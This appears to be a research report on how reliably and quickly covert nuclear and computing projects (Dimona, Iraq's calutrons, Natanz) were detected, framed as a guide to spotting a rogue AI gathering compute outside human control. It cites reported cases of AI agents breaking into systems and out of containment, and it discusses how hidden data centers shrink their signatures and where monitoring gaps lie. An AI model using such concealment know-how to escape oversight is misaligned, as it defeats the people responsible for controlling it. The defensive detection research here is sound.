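# How reliably and how quickly covert industrial and computing projects have been detected

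## What counts as detection and how the delay is measured

A covert project is one whose existence, purpose or scale its operators try to hide from people who would object. States have hidden nuclear plants and germ-weapons factories, companies have kept making banned chemicals, and criminals run secret cryptocurrency mines and networks of hijacked computers. For some of these projects, there is now a fair record of what signs they gave off, who noticed and how long that took. The record also bears on whether anyone would notice in time if an AI system outside human control began to gather computers, money and factories, for which there are no past cases to study.

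The small end of that scenario is already close. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of AI agents used inside leading AI companies, judged it plausible that those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents operating without the knowledge or agreement of the people responsible for it, and that they had both a reason and an opportunity to do so. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the deployment they could have started as minimal. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, lists two kinds of rogue behavior that have already happened, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment, and two that remain hypothetical, full escape and infiltration as an insider. The large end is loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the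 definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Detection matters most between those two ends, when a project is big enough to leave traces but still small enough to stop.

### Five dates

People who write about hidden projects tend to give a single figure for how long one stayed secret, often without making clear which two dates they measured between. It helps to distinguish five dates. The *start* is when someone first commits money or staff, possibly years before anything is built. The *first recorded signal* is the earliest trace that someone kept on file, whether or not anyone understood it. *Recognition* comes when an outside party works out what the project is. *Public disclosure* can come long after recognition, since an intelligence service that publishes what it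 knows may lose its source. *Effective action* is whatever stops the project or keeps it small.

Detection lag is the time from a project's start to its recognition. Warning time is the time from recognition until the project can do what others fear. The end of warning time is a sixth date, which usually has to be estimated.

Take an invented case, in which a government builds a secret weapons plant inside a hill.

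| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | A ministry approves the plant and orders equipment | Start of work |
| March 2012 | Crews begin to dig | A later candidate for the start |
| June 2012 | A commercial satellite photographs the spoil heap, and nobody looks closely | First recorded signal |
| September 2015 | A foreign intelligence service, helped by a defecting engineer, concludes that it is a weapons plant | Recognition |
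| November 2017 | A newspaper publishes the location | Public disclosure |
| January 2018 | The plant can produce weapons in quantity | Feared capability |
| May 2019 | The government closes the plant under a negotiated deal | Effective action |

The detection lag here is five and a half years. It falls to three and a half if measured from the start of digging, and rises to seven years and eight months if newspaper reports are used to date the detection. The intelligence service had two years and four months of warning and newspaper readers had two months, but the closure still came sixteen months too late. Writers could therefore cite this plant as either a success or a failure for intelligence without getting any dates wrong.

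In real cases, the start date is often uncertain. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, by Harrington and Wei, studies price-fixing cartels, whose official start is either the earliest date for which evidence survives or a date that the defendants negotiated with the authorities. That date is unlikely to fall before the true start, so recorded durations tend to be too short. The same is presumably true of a secret plant whose first purchase orders nobody has seen. Statisticians use the term "censoring" when an event is known to have happened but its exact date is not. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists censoring among the three main biases in data on delays.

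The date of recognition is also hard to fix, because suspicion grows gradually. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, allows for this by using five warning levels, starting at Level 0, where no indicators have appeared. For historical cases, a workable convention is to date recognition to when an outside party first correctly identifies the project's purpose and is confident enough to report it. People can still disagree about that date, sometimes by a year or two.

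### Warning time depends on what the project still needs

The harm done by a detection lag depends on how much longer the project needs to finish, so a lag of five years can do less harm than a lag of one week. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, plans its inspections around conversion time, which its safeguards glossary defines as the time required to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, the estimate is seven to ten days. Compounds such as oxides take one to three weeks, material still inside irradiated fuel takes one to three months, and uranium enriched below 20 percent takes three to twelve months. These figures assume that the necessary plants exist, that the operators have tested their processes and that the non-nuclear parts are ready.

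Inspectors then have to be at least as quick as the conversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The IAEA uses "detection time" to mean the time available for detection, whereas detection lag is the time that observers actually took. American law has a similar idea, the "timely warning" standard. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, examines how it applies when the United States consents in advance to another country's reprocessing of spent reactor fuel.

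With AI, the time budget could be very small. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect an AI system beyond human control. They observe that investigation from open sources takes hours, days or weeks, while a capable agent might acquire resources and copy itself far faster. Gruetzemacher likewise allows that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can decide how to respond. Factories and power plants take longer to build than software takes to spread, so any estimate of the warning time needs a model of how the whole project would grow.

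Recognition must also lead to action. Gruetzemacher separates detection from verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery, and each of these steps uses some of the warning time.

### Existence, purpose, size and operator

Detecting a site may be easier than identifying what it is. A computing site with capacity equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draws roughly 10 megawatts day and night, which shows up in an electric utility's records. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the size of the load does not identify the site as an AI facility. Similarly, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that some detection methods may not, on their own, distinguish an underground data center from other underground construction.

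An observer can put an upper limit on the size of a secret site without knowing where it is, or whether there is one at all. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly that many.

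The operator may be the hardest thing to establish, and with AI, the operator might not be a person. Bollinger and colleagues describe a social media platform marketed as populated purely by AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant proportion of the accounts. It is just as possible to mistake an AI for a person. Three security and safety experts told them that, at the level of a single step in a cyberattack, an autonomous AI looks almost the same as an AI with a human giving the orders. In their view, a better clue is excessive effort, meaning far more thoroughness than the task requires or the skill of a state-level attacker used on something trivial. The three experts had no confirmed case of a fully autonomous AI attack on which to test this judgment.

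A claim that a government "knew about" a secret site could therefore mean that it knew any of these things. An intelligence service can watch a construction site for years while being wrong about its purpose, and under the definition above, those years count toward the detection lag.

### Signatures and the people who see them

A signature is an observable trace of an activity. Industrial and computing projects give off heat, use power, release substances into air and water, and require purchases, permits and staff. Computing projects also send traffic over networks. Some signatures fade as a project shrinks, and Koopmanschap and Barten work this out for AI sites seen from above. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but the site needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. This stands out because only 3 percent of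 American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier of satellite images that detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of the only four below, but they warn that the threshold rests on this single analysis.

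An operator can also reduce or disguise the signature itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce about that much, so a state might keep even a very large site off the grid. The IAEA's list of nuclear concealment methods includes falsifying records, tampering with cameras, using dummy fuel assemblies, borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, and obstructing inspectors. But concealment also leaves traces. Investigators told Bollinger and colleagues that a complete absence of online information about someone, including email traces and old accounts, is now suspicious in itself.

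A data center's paper trail and workforce are harder to reduce than its heat. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' documents could reveal hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists the people involved in such a site, from AI researchers to cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Any of them could become a human source, which here means a defector, spy, whistleblower or other insider who reveals a project. Smaller sites involve fewer such people, so this signature weakens too, but camouflage cannot remove it.

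Different observers have access to different evidence. Intelligence services have satellites, intercepted communications and spies, but keep most of what they learn secret. Inspectors can enter a building and take measurements, but only if they know it exists. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that for undeclared facilities, which a state was obliged to report but did not, nuclear inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information. Utilities monitor electricity use, usually for billing. Atmospheric scientists measure gases for other purposes and may discover a factory by accident. Security firms watch network traffic and malicious software, and journalists use leaks, public records and, increasingly, commercial satellite images.

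The observer best placed to detect something is often not looking for it. Bollinger and colleagues think this is true of rogue AI agents. They consider network traffic to the companies that run advanced models the most reliable place to catch such an agent at work, but say the cloud providers who can see that traffic are not the ones now monitoring for it. A good part of many detection delays may arise this way, because somebody had the signal on file but no reason to interpret it.

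### The hazard rate and the missing projects

Suppose outsiders have a 15 percent chance each year of finding any project that is still hidden. That chance per unit of time is the hazard rate. If it stays constant, 85 percent of projects stay hidden through their first year, about 44 percent for five years and about 20 percent for ten. The average lag before detection is one divided by 0.15, or a little under seven years. In practice the rate changes. Digging raises it, a finished plant with a quiet routine probably lowers it, and one resentful employee can raise it suddenly.

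Averaging the lags of discovered projects gives a distorted estimate of the hazard rate, because it leaves out projects that nobody has found yet. The most common distortion is right truncation, which Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* using deaths from COVID-19. Among people who had died of the disease by 5 April 2020, those who fell ill on 31 March must have died within days, because anyone who survived longer was not yet in the data. Similarly, a list of covert projects drawn up at the end of 2026 can include a project begun in 2006 that took twenty years to find, but it can include one begun in 2024 only if someone found it within three years. Recent projects on the list therefore all have short lags, which biases the whole list toward quick detection. The list also cannot show what share of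 projects stay hidden for longer than the period it covers. Seaman and colleagues warn that a curve may fit the observed delays perfectly and still be wrong about longer ones.

If the number of new projects is also growing, as with AI agents, recent starts make up a larger share of the list, which further biases the measured delays toward short ones. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* describes this growth effect as a separate bias from truncation.

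Some distortions run the other way. Harrington and Wei show that if all cartels face the same odds of collapse and discovery, discovered cartels last as long on average as the rest. If some cartels are easier to discover, they are overrepresented in the sample, which then understates the true average duration. If some are more likely to collapse, they tend to end before anyone discovers them, so the sample overstates the average. Harrington and Wei suggest that this reasoning could extend to other illegal conspiracies, such as drug gangs and counterfeiting rings. Their model removes truncation by assuming that cartels have always formed at a steady rate. That assumption fits badly for a kind of project that is only a few years old, such as AI chip smuggling.

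Economists had often read a figure of about 15 percent a year as the chance that a cartel gets caught. In the same analysis, Harrington and Wei point out that this is the chance that a cartel ends, through either discovery or collapse, and that durations alone cannot separate the two. The share of cartels that nobody ever discovers could therefore be close to zero or close to 100 percent. Estimating how reliably outsiders find covert projects requires evidence beyond the list of detected cases, and how to account for missing cases numerically depends on what evidence of that kind exists.

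### What each kind of case can stand for

A case is useful here only if documents can establish at least when work began and when the project was recognized, which favors projects that somebody investigated thoroughly. No past project resembles a rogue AI in every respect. One investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that the analogy with human adversaries was "more restrictive than helpful", because human groups have budgets, legal worries and bureaucracies that an analyst can reason from, and an escaped AI might have none of these. This objection is strongest for motives. The physical evidence from past cases should be more applicable, because machines need electricity and cooling no matter who runs them.

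In Israel, Iraq and Iran, states with money and territory built heavy industry for nuclear programs while the best-equipped observers in the world were watching. Baker finds the nuclear comparison useful for AI because both involve well-resourced adversaries, protected secrets and nationwide inventories of equipment with civilian uses. But that argument concerns treaties between states, and a rogue AI would not be party to one. Intelligence estimates of nuclear programs are also useful because they include false alarms, which a list of discoveries omits.

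Soviet biological weapons work is an example of activity that can look like legitimate research from the outside. By contrast, illegal producers of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, could hide their factories but not the gas that leaked into the air. Hidden cryptocurrency mines are the closest physical match for a small secret data center because they draw power just as steadily and give off the same heat. Smuggled AI chips and undeclared data centers involve the hardware that a rogue AI would want. Botnets, networks of hijacked devices under one operator's remote control, show how long someone can hold stolen computing power without building anything. Only the cases of AI agents using computers without permission had an AI as the operator, and those agents have not yet gone as far as the full escape that Sourbut still classes as hypothetical.

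## Israel's reactor at Dimona and Iraq's uranium enrichment before 1991

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and has to be extracted from it chemically, or highly enriched uranium. Israel pursued plutonium in the late 1950s, and Iraq pursued mainly enriched uranium in the 1980s. Both projects were large but went unrecognized for years, even though outsiders had evidence of them.

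### Dimona before December 1960

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, ordered a secret study of how the country could build a nuclear program capable of producing weapons. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, a young defense official, who found a supplier in France. According to Cohen and Burr (2015), *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, France agreed in October 1957 to supply a large plutonium-producing reactor like its own at Marcoule. Digging began near the desert town of Dimona in early 1958. In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which this type of reactor needs to run on natural uranium.

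American officials had hints almost from the start. In March 1958 the State Department noticed a newspaper report that France was supplying Israel with uranium, and told its embassy in Tel Aviv to investigate. The chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, Ernst David Bergmann, told an embassy officer that the report was wrong, but he also mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant the small research reactor the United States was providing at Soreq. Someone filed the embassy's account under research and development, where a nuclear specialist was unlikely to look. In the same year, U-2 spy planes photographed the excavation at Dimona. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled decades later that the center judged the site "probable" nuclear work and that its director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react.

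Two more leads were missed. In mid-1959, a secret source reported on the site, but analysts discounted the report because other details in it were demonstrably untrue, according to an official review quoted in the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. In June 1959, Norway's foreign ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission about the heavy water sale, but the memo of that conversation stayed at the middle levels of the bureaucracy until December 1960. British officials also knew of the sale because the heavy water came from British surplus. Some wanted to tell Washington, but the British government never did.

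U.S. officials finally responded to a lead based on gossip. In late July 1960, an employee of the American company that had built the Soreq reactor told the embassy that French workers were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. The report took weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, and the State Department gave the CIA's follow-up questions only "routine" priority when it sent them out in October.

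Israeli officials had meanwhile been improvising cover stories. When the American ambassador asked about the construction site during a helicopter tour, his host, Addy Cohen of the treasury, told him it was a textile plant. Other Americans heard that it was a weather station, a metallurgical laboratory, an agricultural experiment station or part of a new university. A close look would have disproved these stories, because the reactor's dome was plainly visible in photographs that military attachés took late in 1960.

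The decisive evidence came from a human source, Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan. He visited Israel as a consultant in November 1960 and noticed that the country was training far more nuclear staff than its declared program needed. Someone at one institute let slip that a laboratory expected to handle gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg briefed officials in Washington on 1 December, and a week later a formal intelligence estimate stated that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose" of the complex. Newspapers reported the story within days, and Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research.

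American intelligence chiefs ordered a review of why this had taken so long. The reviewers concluded in January 1961 that the agencies could have seen through the secrecy at least a year earlier. They blamed the delay mainly on officials losing track of important reports and failing to connect them, rather than on a lack of information. Their account may be incomplete, since it leaves out the U-2 flights. Some retired officials later told Cohen that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held reports back, and others believed that Eisenhower had known and chosen not to interfere. If so, a few people recognized the project within months of the first digging. But that version depends on interviews given about thirty years later, and documents don't show that the government was confident about the reactor's purpose until December 1960.

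Other intelligence services did no better. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* compares British and German assessments of Israel's program. In 1961 British analysts thought the program was "partly military". In 1965 they estimated that Israel could test a weapon at the end of 1966 at the earliest, which was close to the real timetable, though they thought its leaders would probably hold off. West Germany's foreign intelligence service was still reporting in 1985 that it had no proof of operational Israeli weapons. East Germany's Stasi relied largely on information from Western governments and remained unsure until it was dissolved. East German military intelligence said in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but the Stasi did not believe that figure.

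### What American visitors saw at Dimona

After 1960, American officials became less certain that the Dimona project included a reprocessing plant, which a country needs to separate plutonium for bombs from a reactor's spent fuel. On 2 December 1960 a committee of American nuclear intelligence specialists had correctly reported that it did. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe the committee's report as the only known American intelligence report to state this unequivocally. Until the late 1960s, every later estimate that has come to light treated whether Dimona had such a plant as unsettled.

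The plant was deep underground. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied it under a separate contract and kept working after President de Gaulle ended his government's part in the project in 1960. American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969 according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, or nine times according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). Before each visit, the staff spent weeks disguising parts of the site. They then presented the site as a training center for a future nuclear power industry.

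The three American scientists who visited Dimona in January 1964 spent about eleven hours there and believed they had inspected every significant facility. They judged that Israel would need two or three years to make a bomb once it decided to, because it would first have to build a reprocessing plant. Israel was already building one beneath the site. The Americans asked for two days for the 1965 visit and were given one. The 1966 team did consider the possibility of deception, and recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant.

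In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that the reprocessing plant was finished or nearly finished, and that Israel could have a bomb within six to eight weeks. State Department analysts found some of this plausible and wanted the next inspectors to look into it. In April the inspectors reported that no such plant existed or was being built. About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

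The visits may have left Washington worse informed than it had been in December 1960, because each clean report counted as evidence against the existence of a plant that the visitors had no means of finding.

### Iraq's choice of an old method

Iraqi officials dated their secret enrichment program to 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the program, recommended enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS).

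Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment methods exploit the small difference in weight. In electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), operators vaporize a uranium compound, give the uranium atoms an electric charge and shoot them as a beam through a strong magnetic field in a vacuum. The field bends the beam into a curve whose radius grows with the square root of an atom's mass, so uranium-238 follows a path about 0.6 percent wider than uranium-235. With a radius of one meter, the two beams land about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle, and separate graphite collectors catch them.

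The difficulty is producing enough uranium-235. The Iraqis designed their ion sources, the devices that produce the beam, for a current of 150 milliamps. At that current, one source delivers about 32 grams of uranium a day, of which less than a quarter of a gram is uranium-235. If it ran 55 percent of the time, as the Iraqis planned, it would yield at most about 46 grams of uranium-235 a year. Producing 15 kilograms a year from natural uranium therefore takes more than 300 ion sources, along with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

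The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and abandoned them once it had a cheaper process, so analysts considered the method obsolete. Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams sent to Iraq in 1991, objects in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that 46 years of progress in computers and particle accelerators had changed what the method could do, at least for a government that did not care about cost. Two other inspectors, Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, call the failure to consider EMIS a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. The method suited Iraq because much of the design information was public, the country had spare hydroelectric power, and the main equipment was not on export control lists.

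At least one outsider, the physicist Gsponer (2001), writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen this method. If he was right, the program began before the bombing that Iraqi officials said prompted it. But he wrote his report in 1995, four years after inspectors found the machines, so it is weak evidence for an earlier start.

### How Iraq hid an industrial program

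By 1991 Iraq's whole nuclear program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and had cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Its scientists developed the separators at Tuwaitha, the country's declared nuclear research center, and worked on bomb design mainly at Al Atheer. The first full-scale enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad, and a duplicate was under construction at Ash Sharqat in northern Iraq. Tarmiya alone was to cost $2 billion to $3 billion, and had a 175-megawatt electrical substation, more than enough to power 100,000 H100 chips. It had no air defenses or rings of fences to attract attention, because the surrounding area was already closed to civilians.

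Iraq depended heavily on foreign suppliers and hid the purpose of its purchases from them, according to *EMIS Procurement*, a case study by the Institute for Science and International Security on exportcontrols.info. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, so Iraq bought about 40 from seven companies and copied some of them. It ordered iron for the magnets in rough shapes and finished the pieces in Iraq. The graphite it bought was just below the grade that would have required an export permit. Iraqi officials worried most about the specialized copper conductors, but a Finnish company delivered about 800 tonnes of them between 1983 and 1990, apparently without becoming suspicious.

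The Yugoslav company that built Tarmiya believed it was working on a factory for heavy military equipment. Its staff could not enter a building after handing it over, so they never saw a separator. They noticed that the Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult someone else on technical questions, and wrongly concluded that a Western European company was secretly supplying the technology.

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare its nuclear material and let the agency check it. The inspectors checked the areas that held declared material, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi scientists built several generations of separators elsewhere on the site. They also secretly produced about 3 grams of plutonium using one of the inspected reactors. The IAEA could demand a special inspection of a suspicious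 place, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had given it grounds to do so in Iraq. Its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

### War and a defector

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the embargo that followed stopped work on Tarmiya when most of its buildings were complete. During the Gulf War in early 1991, American planners thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, which persuaded the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed it and its twin at Ash Sharqat without knowing what either plant was for.

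The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and admit inspectors, who first arrived on 14 May 1991. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was for making transformers, they noticed a power supply far too large for that purpose and rows of identical electrical cabinets. During their visit, an electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project. Satellite or aircraft images showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors left. Veterans of the wartime American calutron (EMIS) program then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, and the evidence began to point to EMIS there.

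The second team looked for the discs, which were parts of magnets. Guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and when they let it in, the equipment was gone. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. While guards argued at the gate, inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove around the camp and photographed the convoy as Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that the IAEA had not known about.

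This admission was still incomplete. According to IAEA findings reproduced by FAS, Iraq continued to deny the purpose of Al Atheer and to conceal where it had developed its centrifuges. It acknowledged research on weapons only in October, after inspectors had seized design documents in Baghdad and been held in a parking lot standoff for several days. Getting that acknowledgement took five months of inspections in a defeated country, with access rights that no inspectors had held before.

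### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Estimates of how soon Iraq could have produced enough material for a bomb differ by several years. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough for one bomb. They calculated that Tarmiya could produce 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs, if all 70 of its planned main separators worked as designed. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated a lower output of 10 to 15 kilograms a year and expected full operation only by the mid-1990s.

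The slower estimate fits the early pace of construction better. Workers had been installing about one separator a month since January 1990, and at that rate they would not have finished all 70 until late 1995. But they could have sped up, and 17 more were being assembled when the war began. Only eight separators were running, and in Davis and Kay's example, the ion sources were available 15 to 25 percent of the time instead of the planned 55. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq declared a total output of about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium, which at the stated enrichment levels contains less than 70 grams of uranium-235.

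Iraq had two possible ways to get bomb material sooner. Starting from low-enriched uranium would have more than tripled Tarmiya's output, and Iraq said that it had asked Brazil for some around the end of 1989, without success. After invading Kuwait, it also began a crash program to use the highly enriched reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA was already monitoring. The agency's planning figures put the time needed to convert irradiated fuel of this kind into bomb parts at one to three months, so Iraq could in principle have done it between two half-yearly visits. It would still have needed a working bomb design, and inspectors who reviewed Iraq's account in October 1991 found that it did not yet have one. The Acronym Institute reports that the IAEA later found no sign that Iraq had made a weapon.

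### Two ways to miss a large project

| Stage | Dimona | Iraq's EMIS program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 1957 (agreement with France); secret study from 1955 | 1981 (decision); work on Tarmiya from September 1986 |
| First recorded signal | Spring 1958 (press report, Bergmann's remark, aerial photographs) | About 1982–83 (suppliers' order books) |
| Recognition | December 1960 | June 1991 |
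| Public disclosure | December 1960 | July 1991 |
| Feared capability | May or June 1967 | Not reached; estimates run from 1992 to the mid-1990s |
| Effective action | None | Early 1991 (bombing) |

The detection lag was a little over three years for Dimona and about ten for Iraq, yet only Israel got a bomb. The United States had more than six years of warning about Dimona and used them mostly to ask for assurances and visits. Cohen and Burr think that pressure on France and Norway a year or two earlier might have stopped the project while it was still fragile. That is plausible, but Saint-Gobain's willingness to carry on without its government suggests that the pressure would have had to come before the main contracts were well advanced. In Iraq, Tarmiya was bombed during the war over Kuwait, before anyone outside the country knew what it was. Without that war, it might well have been running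 at full capacity before they found out.

In 1958 the State Department was already asking about Israel's nuclear work and its dealings with France, though not about a secret reactor. According to the official review, the agencies had enough information by the end of 1959 to see through the secrecy. A single analyst with access to all the files might have worked it out. Sharing files would have helped much less with Iraq, because the most revealing records were orders for iron, copper and power supplies, spread among companies in many countries, and nobody thought of these goods as nuclear. Even analysts who had identified Tarmiya as suspicious tried to match it to the types of plant they knew. Inspectors on the ground made progress by noticing that the site's electricity supply did not fit its stated use, which they could do without first guessing the enrichment method.

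Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that small clandestine programs lack the large infrastructure that exposed Soviet programs, and that often only human sources can reveal what is happening. People did provide the decisive information about Dimona and Iraq, but both programs had visible infrastructure. Gomberg and the Iraqi engineer mattered because they could explain what others had already photographed.

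### New rules for inspectors

Iraq's success in hiding work at Tuwaitha made American analysts readier to assume the worst about Iraq, as they wrongly did in 2003. It also embarrassed the IAEA into changing its methods. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed its right to demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and told states to report new nuclear facilities when they decide to build them, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrives. The agency also began to accept intelligence from governments. It first tried to use the special inspection power against a suspected violator in 1993, in North Korea, which refused.

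The board did not approve a broader reform until May 1997, when it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing inspection agreements. A state that adopts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, including those that hold no nuclear material. It must also declare relevant research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, expressly including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Under these rules, Iraq could not have confined inspectors to a quarter of Tuwaitha without openly breaking its commitments. A plant like Tarmiya would have been harder to detect, because inspectors would still have needed a reason to ask about it. The protocol also applies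 only in states that have agreed to it.

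## Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow

Iran enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, which need very little electricity, unlike the Iraqi separators whose heavy power use made inspectors at the site suspicious. Western governments nevertheless knew about Iran's two main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, before either had enriched any uranium. Over the same years, they missed many of the smaller sites where Iran worked on the bomb itself.

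### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to see

A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium. The spin presses the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, slightly harder against the wall. The gas nearer the axis therefore holds slightly more uranium-235, and the machine draws off the two streams separately. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many in a series of stages called a cascade. Even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade.

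The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps the same gas through porous barriers. In each diffusion stage, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream is at most 1.004 times the ratio in the waste stream, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 times in a centrifuge. A diffusion plant therefore needs hundreds or thousands of large compressors and uses about 10,000 watts per square meter of floor. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, much like a restaurant, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* estimates more cautiously that a whole centrifuge plant might use as little as a tenth of the power of a diffusion plant. Centrifuge plants also leak very little gas, because most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure. Instruments cannot detect these leaks from more than a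 few kilometers away, so the leaks are little help in finding a plant whose location is unknown.

A plant can be smaller still if its operators start with partly enriched uranium. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work, which is

P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. By this formula, producing a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 193 units of work from natural uranium, 54 from reactor fuel at 3.5 percent, and only 2 from uranium at 60 percent. These figures assume that the waste contains 0.3, 0.7 and 20 percent uranium-235 respectively.

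About 2,000 old-model centrifuges, fed with reactor-grade uranium, could make 90 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year in a 500-square-meter building. At the typical power density, that building would draw about 80 kilowatts, roughly the same as 80 H100 chips. Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, meant to make less than 90 kilograms a year from natural uranium, had a substation that could supply about 2,000 times as much power.

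### Natanz

Iran got its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied European designs. Construction at Natanz, about 250 kilometers south of Tehran, probably began in 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003). Iran was building a pilot plant there and a much larger commercial plant, partly below ground.

Many accounts credit the discovery of Natanz to the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group that named the site at a press conference in August 2002. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). His main evidence is a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials had told Hibbs that American analysts had suspected for about a year that Natanz was an enrichment plant, based on reconnaissance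 images and purchase records, and that the IAEA had received the site's coordinates about six months earlier. The opposition group instead thought the site was for making nuclear fuel. Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, was the first to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002.

Intelligence officials said within months that they had already known about Natanz, and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed when his agency had received the information. This makes the officials' claim more credible, although they had an obvious motive to make it. Accounts differ on the date. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) cites reports of an American briefing nearly three months before the press conference, while *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis 2007) puts the gap at a few weeks. Lewis also claims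 that someone leaked the American findings to the opposition group, which is harder to check.

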